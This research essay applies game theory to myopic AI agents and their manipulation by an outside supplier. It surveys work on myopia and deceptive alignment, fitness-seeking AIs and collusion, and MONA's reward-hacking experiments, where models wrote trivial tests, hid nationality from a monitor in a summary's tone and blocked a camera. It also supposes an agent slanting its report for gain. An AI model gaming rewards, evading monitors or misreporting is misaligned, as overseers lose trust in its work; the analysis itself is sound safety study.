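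*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) combines a costly threat with a way to decide when to use it. The simulated agents differ in how many layers of reasoning they can use. One agent may think about what its opponent wants, while another also thinks about what the opponent believes about it. An agent with fewer layers can't correctly model one with more, but it may notice that its opponent's behavior doesn't fit any model it has.

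Their main test is an ultimatum game repeated for 12 rounds. In each round a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. The receiver thinks the sender either makes random offers or is a simple bargainer who will improve a rejected offer up to a limit. The actual sender has an extra layer of reasoning and uses it as follows:

1. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a simple bargainer would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random.
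2. Refusing a random offer can't improve the next one, so the receiver starts accepting whatever it gets.
3. The sender cuts its offers sharply. Every series of offers is equally likely to come from a random sender, so the low offers don't change the receiver's mind.

The sender keeps 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expects, depending on how much the sender insists on keeping.

Alon and colleagues then give the receiver two checks. One compares the pattern of offers with simulated patterns from each kind of sender the receiver knows, using a file-compression program to detect too much repetition. The other tests whether the receiver's total earnings are within the expected range. If no known kind of sender passes both checks, the receiver rejects every later offer, even though this costs the receiver money too.

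The sender knows about the checks and avoids setting them off. It still pretends to be random, but it has to vary its offers and let the receiver earn more. The ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's falls in both settings that Alon and colleagues illustrate, by more than 40 percent in one of them. Under stricter settings, the more demanding sender won't deal with the receiver at all. The receiver may also mistake a truly random sender for a deceiver and reject harmless offers. No single setting works best against every sender, and some reduce the receiver's earnings by more than half.

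The second test is a zero-sum game in which the row player may know which of two payoff tables applies, while the column player has to infer it from the row player's moves. A row player who bluffs about the table averages 7 points more than a column player who takes the moves at face value. But a column player with one more layer of reasoning detects the bluff and wins 2 points a round from the row player. Alon and colleagues therefore give the bluffing row player a check for unusual behavior. When the check detects it, the row player switches to the action with the best worst-case result, which amounts to playing honestly, and both players then get 0.

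These agents have a different problem from the myopic firm's. They start with inaccurate models, and the receiver in the ultimatum game plans ahead. An accurate myopic firm is never surprised, so a check for surprising behavior would never be triggered. Even if it were, the firm would keep accepting any positive offer unless someone had built in a refusal. The automatic threat does apply to the myopic firm, because it doesn't depend on whether the agent would gain by carrying it out at that moment.

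The myopic firm could carry out its threat when its profit falls, rather than when it is surprised. Suppose it best-responds as usual but switches to making 4 units forever if its average profit over seven rounds drops below 14. A patient firm that knows this can make 6 units in two rounds out of every seven. The myopic firm then averages exactly 14, and the patient firm averages about 16.6. A higher threshold would force the patient firm to make 6 units less often, but it would also make the threat easier to trigger by accident.

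### Records, sanctions and shared funds

If the myopic player is a series of short-run firms, each could leave the next a record of what the patient firm has done. The record can change the next firm's best response by improving its estimate of the chance that the patient firm will make 6 units, but it can't change what making 3 or 4 units would earn against a given output. A successor that reads that the patient firm made 6 units in each of a hundred rounds will make 3.

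In the two-firm game, erasing the record would protect these firms better than sharing it. If each departing firm tells its successor nothing, the patient firm's output today can't affect what anyone expects tomorrow. It therefore makes 4 units, its best output in every round, and each new firm can work this out and make 4 as well. Schelling notes a similar benefit from rotating watchmen and police officers, which protects them from threats as well as bribes. But losing the record would hurt customers in the product-choice game, where a firm provides high quality only if later customers will hear about it.

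A sanction changes the payoffs. The patient firm earns 2 more at (6,3) than at (4,4), so a fine of more than 2 each time it makes 6 units removes its reason to make 6 in every round. Deterring a patient firm with a reputation for randomizing would take a larger fine. If it makes 6 half the time, it earns about 19 before fines, which is 3 more than at (4,4). It pays the fine in only half the rounds, so the fine has to be above 6 to stop it.

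Someone has to observe the output, collect the fine and resist bribes. The patient firm would pay an official up to 2 a round to ignore a steady output of 6 units. The fine also hurts buyers, who pay 3 per unit at (6,3) but 4 at (4,4), so a competition authority might not want to protect the myopic firm.

A court that enforces contracts within the round could help in another way. The myopic firm could promise to pay the patient firm 3 for making 4 units. The myopic firm would then earn 13 instead of 9, and the patient firm would earn 19 instead of 18. Even a completely myopic firm would accept this, because the benefit arrives in the same round. But the patient firm can threaten to make 6 units unless it is paid almost 7, which would leave the myopic firm with little more than 9.

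Short-run firms could also pool money to reward resistance. Schelling observes that when unions share strike funds, each union visibly has less reason to avoid a strike. Suppose a fund pays 1.5 to any short-run firm that makes 4 units against the patient firm's 6. That firm gets 9.5 in total, more than the 9 it would earn by yielding, so resisting is in its immediate interest.

The patient firm might try to exhaust the fund by making 6 units in every round. If its discount factor is 0.99, a fund of 61.5, enough to pay for 41 rounds of resistance, makes this unprofitable. Somebody has to provide that money before the first test, and the firms that benefit most may not be in the market yet.

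### Hiding the response

The patient firm gains from making 6 units only if its rival yields, so the myopic firm might try to conceal how it responds. In a single round, as before, making 6 units is profitable only if the rival has more than a two-thirds chance of yielding. A myopic firm that looked stubborn enough would therefore be safe if the patient firm couldn't experiment.

A patient firm can find out whether its rival will yield by making 6 units once. If the rival doesn't yield, the patient firm earns 4 less in that round and then goes back to making 4 units. A myopic rival that models the patient firm accurately foresees the 6 units and makes 3. The patient firm then earns 2 more in that round and can earn 2 more in every later one. The test is worthwhile if the chance that the rival yields is above about 17 percent with a discount factor of 0.9, or about 2 percent with a discount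 factor of 0.99.

To hide how it can be steered, the myopic firm would have to make 4 units during the test and lose 1. A firm with any stake in later rounds might accept that loss, and so might one with a wrong forecast that never changes. A myopic firm with an accurate forecast won't, so it will play its best response, which reveals how to steer it.

Alon and colleagues call this kind of manipulation "black-box" because the manipulator learns how the victim responds to its actions without seeing how the victim decides. It typically requires enough interaction and a victim that doesn't adapt to the manipulator. Hiding how the victim decides may therefore help in a short encounter, or when each test takes substantial resources.

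Schelling describes a stronger form of concealment, in which the threatened person can't receive the threat. A kidnapper can't expect a ransom if there is no way to reach the victim's family. But the person has to be out of reach before the opponent commits. If the patient firm has already bound itself to 6 units, a rival that refuses to find out still has to compete with those units.

### When a fixed refusal backfires

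A binding order to make 4 units helps the myopic firm only if the patient firm can respond to it. If a long-term supply contract already forces the patient firm to make 6, the order lowers the myopic firm's profit from 9 to 8 in every round. The patient firm's profit also falls, by 6 per round.

An owner may be unsure whether the patient firm can still change course. If q is the probability that it can't, the order yields an average of 16 − 8q per round, compared with 9 without it, so the order is worthwhile if q is below seven eighths.

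Other games leave much less room for error. Suppose a crash in Chicken is worth −100 to each driver, while the other outcomes keep their values from 2 to 4. A driver who would otherwise swerve and get 2 can lock the steering wheel and get 4 if the other driver swerves. Locking the wheel is better than swerving only if the chance that the other driver can't turn is below about 2 percent.

The myopic firm can lose less by refusing only some of the time. If a device makes it answer 6 units with 4 in slightly more than a third of rounds, chosen at random, the patient firm averages less than 16 by always making 6. Against an opponent that can't change course, the myopic firm then loses about a third of a unit of profit per round, instead of the 1 it would lose by always refusing. To deter a patient firm that makes 6 only half the time, the device must choose 4 units in over 60 percent of the rounds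 in which the myopic firm would otherwise make 3.

Both sides may also bind themselves before either learns what the other has done. If one firm commits to 6 units and the other to 4, they earn 12 and 8, although each could have earned 16. In Schelling's example, a buyer and a seller bargain over a house by letter, and each letter becomes binding when its author signs it. The buyer may sign a final offer of $16,000 while the seller's final demand of $19,000 is already in the mail. There is then no sale, even though the buyer values the house at $20,000.

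Bargainers can have more room to agree when backing down from a demand carries a penalty than when it is impossible. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models two bargainers who both try to commit and can back down only by taking a penalty that depends on what they demanded. Familiar bargainers agree immediately. As the penalty becomes very high, the model predicts a single division, the Kalai solution, in which the two sides' gains from agreement have a fixed ratio. Other equilibria involve delay.

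The myopic firm's owner could similarly plan to cancel the order if the patient firm still makes 6 units after a set number of rounds. But a patient firm that knows this number can keep making 6 units until the owner cancels. To deter a firm with a discount factor of 0.99 from waiting, the owner would have to keep the order in place for at least 41 rounds, losing 1 per round if the patient firm turns out to be unable to change.

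## Is a myopic AI that understands a manipulator safer, or only easier to steer?

Some AI safety researchers have wanted to build myopic systems on purpose, mainly because they worry about deception. A system that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other aims later is giving up reward now for something it values later. A system that puts no value on later steps has no reason to do this.

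Xu and Hubinger set out this hope and its difficulties in *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021). They imagine a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current training episode but takes away 10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press the button is giving up reward now to have more later, as a deceptive agent would, so they want agents that reliably press it.

Indifference to the next episode may not be enough to make an agent press. Suppose the agent expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, it gains 1, but its predecessor probably pressed too, which takes away 10 and leaves it with −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and it gets 0. So it refrains, although it cares only about its own episode. To prevent this, Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory", under which agents would always defect against copies of themselves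 and could never commit in advance.

An agent that can't commit may reassure a developer who fears long-term scheming, but this inability also lets the patient firm hold the myopic firm to a profit of 9.

A later commenter on the post argues that a common training method, reinforcing each action according to the reward that follows, already favors defection in such cases. But Xu and Hubinger warn that training a system one step at a time doesn't guarantee that it will care only about the current step. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that learned to run to the right because the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level, so its behavior in training didn't reveal what it was pursuing.

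Language models may also lack a stable horizon. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) had them play a quantity-competition game. Some prompts asked for myopic play and others for the highest total over all rounds. When the prompt gave no horizon, the models seemed to waver at random between the two, and the results depended heavily on the model. Models also don't all respond sensibly to the kind of opponent they face. *SODE* (2026) paired models with extortionate and generous opponents. Qwen3-8B clearly adjusted to the difference, Olmo hardly adjusted, and Llama tended to cooperate more with the extortionate opponents.

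Suppose a system maximizes a per-step objective and predicts others well. Whether this makes it safer depends on what a manipulator can still do to it.

### A purchasing agent and a firm supplier

A company uses an AI agent to buy a component every week and scores the agent only on that week's deal. The agent bids high or low while the supplier chooses standard or hard terms. If the agent bids low and the supplier chooses hard terms, the deal fails and the agent buys elsewhere at a worse price. The payoffs are those of the two-firm game, in thousands of dollars, with the supplier's listed first.

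| | Agent bids high | Agent bids low |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier offers standard terms** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |
| **Supplier offers hard terms** | 18, 9 | 12, 8 |

Hard terms reduce how much the company buys, so in any single week the supplier would earn more with standard terms. But this supplier has a year of deals ahead and never softens its terms.

An agent that wrongly expects standard terms every week bids low and earns 416 over the year, while one that understands the supplier bids high and earns 468. The agent's understanding also raises the supplier's total from 624 to 936. Each side would have earned 832 from a year of standard terms and low bids.

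The agent would bid high even if it knew that five failed deals would make the supplier give in, because the benefit would come in weeks that don't count toward its current score.

The agent's quick understanding also helps make hard terms worthwhile for the supplier. If the agent bids low for K weeks before it catches on, the supplier earns 12K + 18(52 − K) over the year, ignoring discounting. This exceeds 832 only if K is 17 or less. In a contract of any length, hard terms are worthwhile if the agent catches on within the first third.

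A rule requiring the agent to reject hard terms by always bidding low would work like the owner's order to the myopic firm's manager. A supplier that knew of the rule would offer standard terms, and the agent would earn 832. If the supplier really can't lower its terms, the rule costs the company 52 over the year.

The agent's understanding can then help the company decide when to use the rule. Suppose half of all suppliers can't change their terms. Applying the rule to everyone earns an average of 12 a week, while exempting these suppliers earns 12.5. The other suppliers would like to pass for inflexible ones, so the exemption works only if the agent can tell them apart.

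A myopic agent has no reason to slant its report if the report affects only the rules for later weeks. But if the company could lift the rule immediately, an agent facing hard terms would gain 1 by claiming that the supplier was inflexible.

### What a manipulator can't easily do

An agent that understands a manipulator can ignore its lies. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which studies language models bargaining by text, describes a seller that would accept $1.29 for a bag of rice but presents $1.95 as a fair price. A buyer that knew the seller's minimum wouldn't believe this. But if the seller won't go below $1.95 and the rice is worth $2.50 to the buyer, a buyer that cares only about this purchase still pays $1.95. The supplier in the purchasing case doesn't need to lie.

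Training against tough opponents may not help either. *Used Car Salesbots?* finds that rewarding models for their bargaining results makes them stronger but less honest bargainers. When buyers and sellers trained together, they reached an aggressive outcome that favored sellers and left the two sides with less in total than before training.

Promises and threats about later weeks don't influence a myopic agent, just as they don't make a myopic player cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. But a manipulator can offer an incentive in the current week. Suppose the supplier offers standard terms and adds a loyalty credit for high bids. The credit adds 1.5 to the agent's score, but the company will never use it. A high bid then scores 16.5 and a low bid 16, so the agent bids high. It does this even if it knows the credit is worthless to the company, because it maximizes its score. The supplier earns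 20 instead of 16, and the company gets 15.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, makes a more general argument of this kind in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026). It uses the term "fitness-seekers" for systems that aim to do well by the standards of their training, for example by getting high reward on the current task. Many of these systems have goals so modest that an adversary can easily satisfy them.

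The adversary might also promise to reward the system later. A believable promise can sway a system that wants reward for its current action and doesn't care when that reward arrives. A per-step objective blocks such promises only if nothing that happens after a step can change that step's score.

A myopic agent can also respond to future penalties if it is unsure what step it is on. Xu and Hubinger change the button so that pressing it takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that cares only about the present will still not press the button if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is already past that step. A manipulator who could confuse an agent about the date might therefore make a distant threat seem immediate.

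A myopic agent also has no long-term scheme that a manipulator could offer to advance. Redwood Research expects a system that cares only about its current reward to report another copy's misconduct if reporting earns more. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that a system concerned with a single action would find it nearly impossible to seize power within that action. But Redwood considers the arguments that collusion is difficult fragile, so it takes little comfort from them.

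An agent without a scheme will also help an adversary for a smaller reward. A system with long-term aims would take into account how helping affected those aims, while the purchasing agent needs only slightly more than 1 extra point this week. Redwood describes how one ambitious copy of an AI might recruit many unambitious copies by promising each a reward.

### What makes the agent easier to steer

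The supplier can work out the agent's bids from its scoring rule. If the company hides the rule, a patient supplier can still find out by testing the agent.

Real agents may be harder to predict from their objectives. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies language models bargaining over supplies when only the buyer knows whether it is large or small. In theory, large buyers should pose as small ones most often when they are impatient, but impatient models did so least often. The models recognized the structure of the problem but fell back on rules of thumb. A manipulator who trusted the theory would have misjudged them, but rules of thumb can be predictable too. Sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly the 60 they would expect before learning anything about the buyer.

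Better prediction makes the agent yield sooner to a firm stance. If it starts with even a slight suspicion that the supplier will never soften, Levine and Fudenberg's limit on the number of rounds it can predict wrongly means it will resist for only a few weeks. An operator could make the agent learn more slowly, but a manipulator can then mislead it by changing course before it catches up.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) comes closest to testing the purchasing case. It paired buyer agents with a seller instructed to be stubborn. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to negotiate reached a deal 40 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting. The trained model's average reward, which balances reaching a deal against the buyer's share of the gains, was 0.117, compared with 0.026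 for GPT-5.4.

The study treats the low deal rates as a failure. That is right if the seller stays stubborn whatever happens, because walking away can't improve the terms. But a seller that could choose whether to be stubborn would have more reason to be so with a buyer that agrees to a deal 40 percent of the time than with one that agrees 7 percent of the time.

The test therefore measures the small gain from replying well to a fixed opponent, but not the larger loss that can follow when the opponent adapts. Researchers could measure that loss by training a separate seller against each buyer and comparing what the buyers earn.

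Identical copies of an agent create a further risk, because a manipulator can test a tactic on one and use the result on the rest. With enough copies, this can be worthwhile even for an impatient manipulator. Suppose a supplier tries hard terms for a week and counts on only one more week of business. If the agent bids low, the supplier loses 4. If it bids high, the supplier gains 2 that week and 2 the next. With one customer, the trial is worthwhile only if the chance of a high bid is above 50 percent. But if 1,000 companies use the same agent, a successful trial on one of them brings 2 that week and 2,000 the next, so the trial is worthwhile if the chance is above about 0.2 percent.

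Defense is also easier when the companies use copies of the same AI. One company that notices the tactic can warn the others, and the developer can change every copy with a single update. If the supplier has to offer everyone the same terms, hard terms stop benefiting it once more than a third of its customers ban high bids, so the rest don't need a ban.

### Rewarding each step for its long-term merit

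*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a way to train a myopic agent that still serves long-term ends. The method addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward through behavior its designers wouldn't want. In multi-step reward hacking, an early action sets up a later one, and neither alone would earn the full reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximizes the expected value of

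rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. MONA trains it to maximize

rₜ + Aₜ,

where Aₜ is an overseer's judgment of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing the action's actual results. The agent can then learn long-term strategies, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this objective the agent has an incentive to influence only the current situation, reward and approval, while an ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence all the later ones. A MONA agent might therefore still try to mislead its overseer about the current action, but it has no incentive to prepare a trick for later.

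In the first of three environments used to test MONA, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. In the first step, the model earned reward for writing valid and correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

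In the second environment, the same kind of model received a loan application. It had to write a summary that left out the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality always predicted it.

Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

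The third environment was a simple grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one block and then push both into the hole, but the one-step agent didn't. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with large errors, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

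These results depend on how the overseer decides what to approve. Trivial tests can be correct, but the programming agent didn't write them. In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, explained that the language model grading the tests was told to check correctness but probably also favored thorough tests. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner argues that a human overseer would also find trivial tests odd, even without knowing what they were for.

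Approval based on results can bring reward hacking back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from the summary, and they based approval on the outcome instead of the overseer's judgment. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary, because the fixed copy responded to the summary's tone.

MONA doesn't prevent one-step tricks, such as telling users what they want to hear. It can also rule out excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues recommend it for possible future systems with strongly superhuman abilities, not current ones.

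### Could the overseer resist the supplier?

The MONA experiments concern agents that cheat for their own reward. None includes an outsider who tries to steer the agent, so we can only infer that MONA would protect against a manipulator. Any such protection would depend on the overseer's foresight.

In the purchasing case, a high bid against hard terms scores 9 and a low bid scores 8. The agent will bid low if the overseer's approval favors the low bid by more than 1. Suppose the overseer has a discount factor of 0.9 and estimates a 5 percent chance that one failed deal will make the supplier give way permanently. Giving way would be worth 7 in every later week, or 63 in present value, so the overseer adds 3.15 to the low bid's score. The agent then bids low, although it still maximizes only this week's score.

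If the overseer believes the supplier's claim that it can't change its terms, the overseer approves both bids equally and the agent bids high. The agent's understanding of the supplier doesn't change this unless the overseer learns what the agent knows, so the manipulator's best target is the overseer.

Filan points out that partial foresight can be the most dangerous kind, because an overseer who foresees a plan's apparent success but not the harmful way it comes about might approve the plan. An overseer who didn't foresee the success, or who also foresaw the harm, would have no reason to approve it. For example, the supplier might offer a cheap exclusive contract. An overseer who expected years of savings might approve it without noticing that the other suppliers would close, leaving the company nowhere else to buy. Lindner thinks such partial foresight is less likely than the alternatives,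 but agrees that it could occur if, say, a prediction market supplied the approval.

The overseer's foresight also lets threats influence a myopic agent that would otherwise ignore them. If the supplier threatens to cut off deliveries next year, an overseer who cares about next year may approve a high bid today. The agent still has a one-step horizon, but its score for that step now depends on what the overseer expects from later steps.

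This protection lasts only as long as the approval does. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests training a system with MONA and then setting the approval close to zero when the system is deployed, so that it pursues the ordinary reward for the task. A purchasing agent whose task was a single week's deal would then go back to bidding high against hard terms.

A company could instead lengthen the scoring period. With the same 5 percent chance, an agent scored on its total over four weeks would hold out in the first week, because it would risk 1 for an expected gain of 0.05 × 3 × 7 = 1.05. Farquhar and colleagues explain that a longer horizon generally makes a system more capable but gives it more room for multi-step reward hacking.

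### When each answer holds

An operator can tell the two kinds of manipulation apart by imagining that the agent knows the manipulator's whole plan. A plan that depends on a lie or a bluff would then fail, so better understanding makes the agent safer against such plans. The supplier's plan would still succeed, because bidding high would still be the agent's best choice for the week.

In that second kind of case, understanding makes the agent easier to steer if three conditions hold: the manipulator prefers the agent's best response to what it would otherwise get, it knows or can discover how the agent responds, and it expects enough future business to cover the cost of its hard line. Many identical customers can supply that business even over a short period. If the supplier would offer hard terms whatever the agent did, understanding can only help the agent, though by just 1 a week.

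A system can face both kinds of manipulator at once. The company would then want an agent that forecasts well enough to detect lies but doesn't base its bids on its forecasts when the supplier offers hard terms.
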